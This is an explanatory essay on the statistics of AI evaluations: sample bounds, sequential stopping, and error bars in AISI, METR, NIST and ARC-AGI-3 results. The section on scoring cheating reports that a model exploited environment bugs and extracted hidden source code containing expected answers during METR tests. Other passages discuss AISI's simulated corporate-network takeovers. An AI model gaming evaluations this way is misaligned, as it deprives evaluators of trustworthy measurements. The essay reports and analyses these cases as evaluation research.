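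The factor log m is sometimes unavoidable, even when V is at most 1. The proof uses m environments, each uniform on half of a small pool of items, where any two halves share about a quarter of the pool. Each environment has its own model, which errs slightly more often on that environment's half than on the other items. An accurate risk profile is therefore enough to identify which of the m models is under test. Each answer is like the toss of a coin with a bias of order ε, which carries information of order ε². Identifying one of m models takes information of order log m, so it requires on the order of (log m)/ε² queries.

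### Infinitely many environments

With infinitely many environments, log m is infinite, but the evaluator may be able to replace them with a finite set. A total variation cover is a finite set of distributions such that every environment lies within a total variation distance of ε/2 of at least one of them. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss in an environment differs by at most ε/2 from the expected loss under that distribution. The evaluator estimates the expected loss under each distribution in the cover to within ε/2 and uses that estimate for every environment within ε/2 of the distribution. Wu and colleagues show that this takes on the order of (1 + V) log(M/δ)/ε² queries, where M is the number of distributions in the cover and V is now the cover's χ²-radius. The million environments in the last example have a cover with a single member, the uniform distribution.

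The paper's main example concerns strings of k bits, where each bit is 1 with probability θ, independently of the others. For addition, a string could record which of the k columns are close carries. An evaluator who doesn't know how common close carries will be when the model is used might want the error rate for every θ from 0 to 1.

Changing θ to θ′ moves the distribution of strings by at most k|θ − θ′| in total variation, so a grid of values spaced ε/k apart is a cover. For k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the grid has 401 values. The Shtarkov sum grows only as √k and is about 6.3 here, so V is at most 5.3. The number of shared queries is of order √k log(k/(εδ))/ε². For δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality gives about 166,000 shared queries, compared with 3.1 million for separate samples at all 401 values.

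A simpler method also works for this family. For any θ, the error rate is a weighted average of the 21 error rates on additions with exactly 0, 1, …, 20 close carries. Estimating each of these to within 0.05 takes 28,287 queries in total and is enough for every θ. The number of queries grows faster with k under this method than with the cover, so the cover needs fewer queries only once additions have several hundred columns.

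### Is the worst case cheaper than the whole profile?

An evaluator may need only the worst-case risk, the largest of the m expected losses. An estimate of the whole profile gives this risk with the same tolerance, because the error in the maximum is at most the largest error in any of the m estimates. Wu and colleagues remark that, without overlap, estimating the worst-case risk is no easier than estimating the whole profile, and they refer to the construction behind their m/ε² bound.

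That construction does not show this. At ε = 0.05, a separate fair coin toss for each environment sets its error probability to 0.4 or 0.6. With 20 environments, the worst-case risk is 0.6 unless all 20 tosses give 0.4, which has a probability below one in a million. A protocol that makes no queries and always reports 0.6 is therefore almost always right.

We can fix the argument by hiding one bad environment among good ones. Let f₀ err with probability just under 0.45 in all 20 environments. For each i, let fᵢ be the same except in environment i, where it errs with probability just over 0.55. The worst-case risks of f₀ and fᵢ differ by more than 2ε, so the protocol must distinguish them, and only queries in environment i can help. This holds for every i, so when testing f₀ the protocol must make about 132 queries on average in each environment, or 2,640 in total. This is the same lower bound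 as for the whole profile, and it again grows as m/ε².

Good models take more queries to evaluate in this way than bad ones. *Sample complexity of partition identification using multi-armed bandits* (2018) finds the same asymmetry in a more general problem, where a tester samples from several random sources, called arms, and asks whether any of them has a mean above a threshold. If one does, the lower bound on the number of samples depends only on the arm that is easiest to recognize as above the threshold. If none does, the tester has to rule out every arm, and the lower bound is a sum over all of them.

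Estimating the worst case does not require the factor log m, so the remark is still not quite right. Median elimination finds an arm whose mean is close to the highest. In each round it samples all the remaining arms equally often and keeps the half with the higher averages. In the version in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026), the tolerance shrinks by a quarter per round, which requires 16/9 times as many samples per arm. But only half as many arms remain, so each round takes about 8/9 as many samples as the one before. The total is of order m log(1/δ)/ε², and estimating the risk of the chosen environment adds little. Estimating the whole profile does require the extra factor log m, at least if the number of queries to each environment is fixed in advance, because all m estimates have to be right.

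For realistic numbers of environments, the saving is theoretical. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) calculates that simply sampling every arm takes fewer samples than median elimination unless there are at least 2¹⁵⁰⁰ arms. The paper's own algorithm needs 18m log(1/δ)/ε² samples for δ below 0.05. For 20 environments at ε = 0.05, that is more than 400,000 samples, while estimating the whole profile takes 26,740.

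### Stopping when the result looks good

So far the number of queries has been fixed in advance. In practice, evaluators watch the results come in and stop when the results look clear. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error after 738 queries, but that limit does not cover an evaluator who also checks after 100, 200 and 300 queries and may stop at any of them. Each check is another chance for the estimate to be off, and errors due to chance often make the results look clear enough to stop.

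Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in 1969. For normally distributed data, ten equally spaced checks raise a failure probability of 5% to about 19%. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times. Methods with a nominal failure probability of 5% made at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of the runs.

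A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every query, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can then stop at any time for any reason. A simple way to build one is to divide δ among the possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how models work internally, allows the interval after n queries a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to δ. With Hoeffding's inequality and ε = δ = 0.05, the interval narrows to ±0.05 after 4,172 queries, compared with 738 for a single check.

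A more economical way is to divide δ among ranges of sample sizes, from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on. Only about log₂ n of these ranges lie below n, so each one can have a larger share of δ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, use an interval of this kind with the half-width

εₙ = √((2 ln(log₂ n + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n).

This reaches 0.05 after about 3,800 queries.

Many newer methods use betting instead. For each candidate value of the error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the gambler's money has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so the evaluator can rule out the value once the money reaches that amount. Suppose δ is 0.05, the candidate value is 0.5, and the gambler always bets half of the money that the next answer will be correct. Each correct answer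 multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight in a row bring it to 25.6. This is more than 1/0.05 = 20, so the evaluator can rule out an error rate of 0.5.

### What Cer-Eval guarantees and saves

Wang and colleagues study the expected loss on one task. They call an algorithm (n, ε, δ)-certified if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops before using n queries and all the intervals it reports contain the true value. The algorithm stops once the interval's half-width is at most ε, so if that interval contains the true value, the final estimate is within ε of it. They define the sample complexity for one particular model and task. Taken literally, this would make the sample complexity zero, so the guarantee has to hold for every model the evaluator might face, as in the (ε, δ) definition.

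Their main theorem gives a sample complexity of order

(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε².

The term ln ln(1/ε) reflects the extra queries needed to allow stopping at any time. It comes from the ranges of sample sizes, since n is of order 1/ε² and there are about log₂ n ranges. If ε is fixed in advance, the evaluator doesn't need these extra queries. The half-width εₙ depends only on n, so the basic algorithm stops after the same number of queries for every model, about 3,800, while a single sample of 738 would meet the same tolerance.

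Stopping early is useful when the precision needed depends on the model, as it does in the case behind the theorem's lower bound. To decide whether an error rate is above or below 0.5, the evaluator can stop once the interval no longer contains 0.5. This typically happens after about 50 queries if the true error rate is 0.1, and after about 3,800 if it is 0.45.

The full Cer-Eval algorithm also tries to choose informative questions. It repeats four steps until the interval is narrow enough or the questions run out.

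1. Divide the test questions into groups, using the results so far to predict which questions will have similar losses.
2. Compute the average loss, its variance and an interval for each group, and combine the groups in proportion to their size.
3. Find the group where one more query would narrow the combined interval the most.
4. Draw a new question from that group and score the model's answer.

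If the model does almost equally well on all the questions in a group, a few queries are enough for that group. But the proof assumes the groups are fixed in advance, and the algorithm chooses them using the same answers it then averages. It gives each question the label of the most similar question in a training set drawn from those already scored. A question in the training set is most similar to itself, so it goes into the group that matches its own loss. This can make the groups look more uniform than they are.

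Wang and colleagues tested four language models on three benchmarks and reported the results for GPT-4o in most detail. They compare tolerances to ε*, the tolerance that Hoeffding's inequality gives for errors in one direction when the evaluator uses the whole benchmark. At a tolerance of 1.5ε*, Cer-Eval saved 30% to 40% of the questions on MMLU and MATH and 10% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. At ε*, it saved 5% to 10% on MMLU and MATH.

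The larger savings come from the looser tolerance. By the two-sided Hoeffding inequality, a single random sample of 55% of the questions achieves 1.5ε*, which saves 45% without any adaptive choices. At that tolerance, Cer-Eval's advantage is that the evaluator can change the target during the test. The 5% to 10% saving at ε* does improve on Hoeffding's inequality, but only slightly. All the reported intervals contained the average over the whole benchmark, but each setting had only 20 runs, and a method that fails 5% of the time would show no failures in 20 runs about 36% of the time.

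Wang and colleagues also ran Cer-Eval on more than 200 models with AlpacaEval. Larger models seemed to need more questions because their scores were closer to 50%, where the variance is highest. Among models that score above 50%, better ones need fewer questions.

Choosing questions adaptively does not always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model would get right, and chose questions based on these predictions. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform random sampling narrowed the confidence sequence faster than the adaptive rules did. This is partly because of importance weighting, which gives a question that the rule rarely selects a very large weight when it comes up. The imaginary gambler then has to place smaller bets and takes longer to rule out wrong values.

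## What the error bars on AI evaluations cover

Evaluators who publish results rarely choose a tolerance and a failure probability in advance. They run as many tests as they can and report the result, with or without an interval. An interval covers only the randomness that the evaluator included when calculating it. To interpret one, a reader therefore needs the same details that the (ε, δ) definition requires: the task family, the capability, the metric, the system under test and the source of the randomness.

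### Ten attempts at one attack

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the Anthropic model completed a full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The takeover has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

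The task family here is a single task, the capability is the probability of a complete takeover, and the metric is the absolute difference. The system under test is one checkpoint with its tools, its instructions and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Since the task is the same each time, the only randomness is response noise.

AISI gives no interval for these success rates, but the two-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson bound provides one. It excludes every success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. The 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2% for 3 of 10, and from 26.2% to 87.8% for 6 of 10.

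These intervals overlap widely. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also did better on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. But even if the earlier one also had ten attempts, a split as uneven as 0 and 3 would occur by chance 21% of the time. Narrowing the interval for one checkpoint to about five percentage points on either side could take 385 attempts and 38.5 billion tokens.

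Neither interval covers other networks. If the two simulations were random draws from a population of networks, n would be 2 no matter how many times the model attempted each one. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a tolerance of 0.96 at δ = 0.05, which is worse than the 0.5 that an evaluator can guarantee without any tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that the model could attack well-defended systems.

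AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first checkpoint, with a shaded band from the lowest run to the highest. As the evaluator adds runs, this band can only widen or stay the same, unlike a confidence interval for the average, which tends to narrow. After ten runs, an eleventh has a chance of up to 2/11, or 18%, of falling outside the band.

### One benchmark or a population of questions

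In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give guidance on the choice between a fixed set of tasks and a wider population. They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and computed separate intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, the two measures from the first section.

A common method computes the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. The resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include the between-item variance. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

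Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, each language model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). The difficulties are random draws from a bell curve whose width the evaluator estimates from the data. This method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions, which narrow the model family F in the (ε, δ) definition. If a language model's results don't follow the assumed pattern, the interval may be too narrow, though the evaluator can check some of the assumptions against the data.

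The method also shows where extra queries would help. On two sets of reasoning problems, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", the models had about the same average score, 83%. On the penguin set, they answered each question more consistently than on the fallacies set, but their performance varied more between questions. Asking the same questions again would therefore help less on the penguin set than on the fallacies set, and adding new questions would help more.

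NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, has a section on analysing and reporting results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST announced in July that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, but they are still a fixed list.

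### How METR resamples its tasks

METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to

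p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, for example, the success rate is 50% on 12-hour tasks and 80% on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

The test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model usually attempts each task six or eight times. METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial datasets.

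1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to this dataset and record h.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded values, and it covers both response noise and the choice of tasks. In its January post on the current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) explains that such intervals describe how the estimate could vary if the measurement were repeated with an entirely new set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval ran from 170 to 729, roughly a factor of two in each direction. Because the errors are multiplicative, the natural metric is the difference between logarithms.

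Extra attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval only a little. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks are in the suite.

The bootstrap treats the task families as random draws, but nobody drew them from a list of all software tasks. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the underlying distribution of tasks as "not super well-defined". For the current suite, METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, updated 53 of them and added 73 new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the new suite. For a GPT-4 version from November 2023, the horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just outside the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution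 of difficulty. If so, the old and new estimates measure different quantities, and the old interval does not account for the difference between them.

The horizon h also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A higher h therefore does not always mean a better model, although h is still a capability in the framework's sense because it depends only on the model's response distributions.

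METR estimates how much several choices and errors outside the interval could change recent results.

| Outside the interval | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range of 0 to 60% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most other models |

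The second row reflects how few long tasks have measured human times. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have times measured from people completing them, and the rest have estimates. METR finds that reasonable alternative analyses generally stay within the published intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide. But most of these alternatives lower the estimate, so they would shift the interval as well as widen it.

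For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the point above which METR considers measurements with the current suite unreliable. It is not a statistical lower limit, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. The upper end of the interval relies on extrapolation, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours and resampling cannot add longer ones.

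AISI has the same difficulty with its cyber time horizons, which use a similar bootstrap and a success rate of 80%. Its suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Even if these tasks were a random sample of all such long tasks, six successes out of six would support only a success rate above 60.7% at 95% confidence, because 0.607⁶ ≈ 0.05. Supporting a rate above 80% would take 14 tasks with no failures, however many attempts the model makes at each. Any more precise conclusion depends on the fitted curve.

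### Three ways to score cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

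| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

These are estimates of three different capabilities. Suppose that on one task a model cheats in 40% of its attempts, solves the task honestly in 30% and fails honestly in 30%. Its success rate is 0.3 if cheating counts as failure, 0.7 if cheating counts as success, and 0.5 if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, because half of the remaining attempts succeed. All three rates are exact, and they differ because each uses a different judge.

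More attempts would therefore not make the three horizons converge. Excluding the cheating attempts also changes the task family, because any task on which the model always cheats drops out. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

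### Two harnesses for one network

A harness is the software that connects a language model to a test. It controls what the model sees at each step and what it can remember. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small visual games without instructions, shows how much the harness can change a score.

The score compares a model's number of actions with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method, and *Schema* (2026) gives it as a formula. Level l of a game has weight l. A completed level earns (h/a)², up to 1.15, where h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions. The game's score is the weighted average over its levels, but cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a model completes the first three of six levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/21, or about 7%. The final score is the average over all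 games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the same set of games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
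|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in both harness and reasoning effort. At equal effort, the harnesses differ by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting. In the framework, the same network with two different harnesses counts as two models, as does Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code, so an error bar on one score would not need to contain the other.

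TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Both of Astra's scores depend on the harness as well as the network. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 25 public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but it also uses these settings in its own products. The 38.3% may matter more to a buyer of those products, and the 13.3% may matter more to someone comparing networks from different developers.

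ARC Prize gives no error bars. The games are deterministic, so if the target is performance on the games in the test, the only randomness comes from the model. Repeated runs would show how large that randomness is and whether it explains the odd result that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. If the target is new games of the same kind, the choice of games is also a source of randomness. According to *Schema*, the set that ARC Prize uses for such evaluations has 55 games. Even if they were independent random draws, Hoeffding's inequality would give a tolerance of 18 points at δ = 0.05.

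The effect of the harness can also be small. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models under both the old and new systems. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old one. GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes under the new system, and o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Both drops were well within the intervals for the choice of tasks.

### Prompt wording as a random choice

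An evaluator can treat the instructions as a random draw instead of fixing them. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability as its average accuracy over a distribution of questions and a distribution of reasonable instructions. In the study, models answered the same multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are general instructions such as "be concise" or "be cautious and verify". The standard deviation of a model's score across these prompts ranged from 0.63 to 2.63, depending on the model.

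If the scores are percentages, using a single random prompt for the whole test gives a standard error of at least 2.63 points for the model whose score varies most with the prompt, however many questions the test contains. Averaging over ten prompts reduces the error from prompt choice to 0.83 points. Drawing a new prompt for every question takes fewer queries. Each item is then a random pair of question and prompt, the responses are independent, and 738 queries are again enough for ε = δ = 0.05. This method can estimate the average score, but it makes it harder to see which prompts cause problems.

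The smallest of these standard deviations may come entirely from response noise rather than from differences between prompts. With 1,000 equally weighted questions and an average within-item variance of 0.04, response noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.63 points between runs. Repeating each prompt would separate this noise from the effect of the prompts. The guarantee also depends on the chosen distribution of prompts. Song and colleagues use only routine, harmless variations, so their average does not cover prompts from a user trying to make the model fail.

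### Claims that a capability is absent

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model cannot do something, such as complete a certain kind of attack. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. By the same reasoning as for the 20 correct additions, no success in n attempts supports the claim p < p₀ at confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Ruling out a success rate of p₀ = 1% or more at δ = 0.05 takes 299 attempts with no successes. At the same δ, 50 failed attempts rule out only rates of 5.8% or more, and ten rule out only rates of 26% or more. The right threshold depends on how many attempts someone could make. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

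Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. They applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

A test also needs a reasonable chance of confirming absence when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 0.2%, a rule that allows no successes in 299 attempts fails to confirm absence 45% of the time. Allowing one success raises the required number of attempts to 473.

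Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential probability ratio test, the method described earlier for two-threshold verdicts. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saving cannot apply to the minimum of 299 trials. If a model's success rate were exactly 1%, a test that declared absence after fewer straight failures would wrongly clear it more than 5% of the time. The saving is possible only compared with larger fixed tests, such as those that allow a few successes.

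When an evaluator tests several capabilities, the number of attempts needed per task depends on what the evaluator reports. Suppose a model has a success rate of exactly 1% on each of ten dangerous tasks, and each test uses 299 independent attempts. The chance that at least one test wrongly reports that the model lacks the capability is then about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi keep this chance below 5% with the Bonferroni correction, an application of the union bound, which raises the number of attempts to 528 per task. But if the evaluator reports only whether all ten capabilities are absent, 299 attempts per task are enough. A report that all ten are absent is wrong only if at least one capability is present and its own test misses it, which has a probability of at most 5%.

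The tasks can also be faulty. In its January post on limitations, METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 above. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. An unsolvable task is more dangerous when an evaluation is used to claim that a model lacks a capability, because every failure on it looks like evidence that the model is harmless.

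### Why δ does not cover weak elicitation

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Let p(e) be the model's success rate with setup e, a particular combination of these. A claim that the model "cannot" do something is about the largest p(e) over all setups a user might try, but a test measures p(e) only for the setups the evaluator chose.

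Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts with a plain prompt and on 20% with better tools. An evaluator who makes 299 attempts with the plain prompt has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes and concluding that the success rate is below 1%. That conclusion is true for the plain prompt, so it is not one of the errors whose probability δ limits. Making 30,000 attempts with the same prompt would measure its success rate more precisely but give no information about the rate with better tools.

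An evaluator who tries 20 setups, with 299 attempts each and no successes, can conclude at 95% confidence that none of the 20 has a success rate of 1% or more. A setup the evaluator didn't try could still do much better. When AISI measures cyber time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses simple agent software. It knows that the results therefore understate what models can do, but accepts this so that it can compare models over time.

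Unlike a failure, a success cannot be the result of weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task establishes a lower bound on a model's capabilities, although it is unclear how far the result carries over to other contexts. One success in ten attempts supports only a success rate above 0.5% at 95% confidence.

Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of an automated evaluation. The order of these steps matters for the error bars, because if an evaluator tries many setups and reports the best score on the same tasks, that score tends to be too high. The same bias arises when a developer tests many models and publishes only the best. METR avoids this by choosing the agent software on a small development set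 and then running the chosen system on a separate, larger set of tasks.
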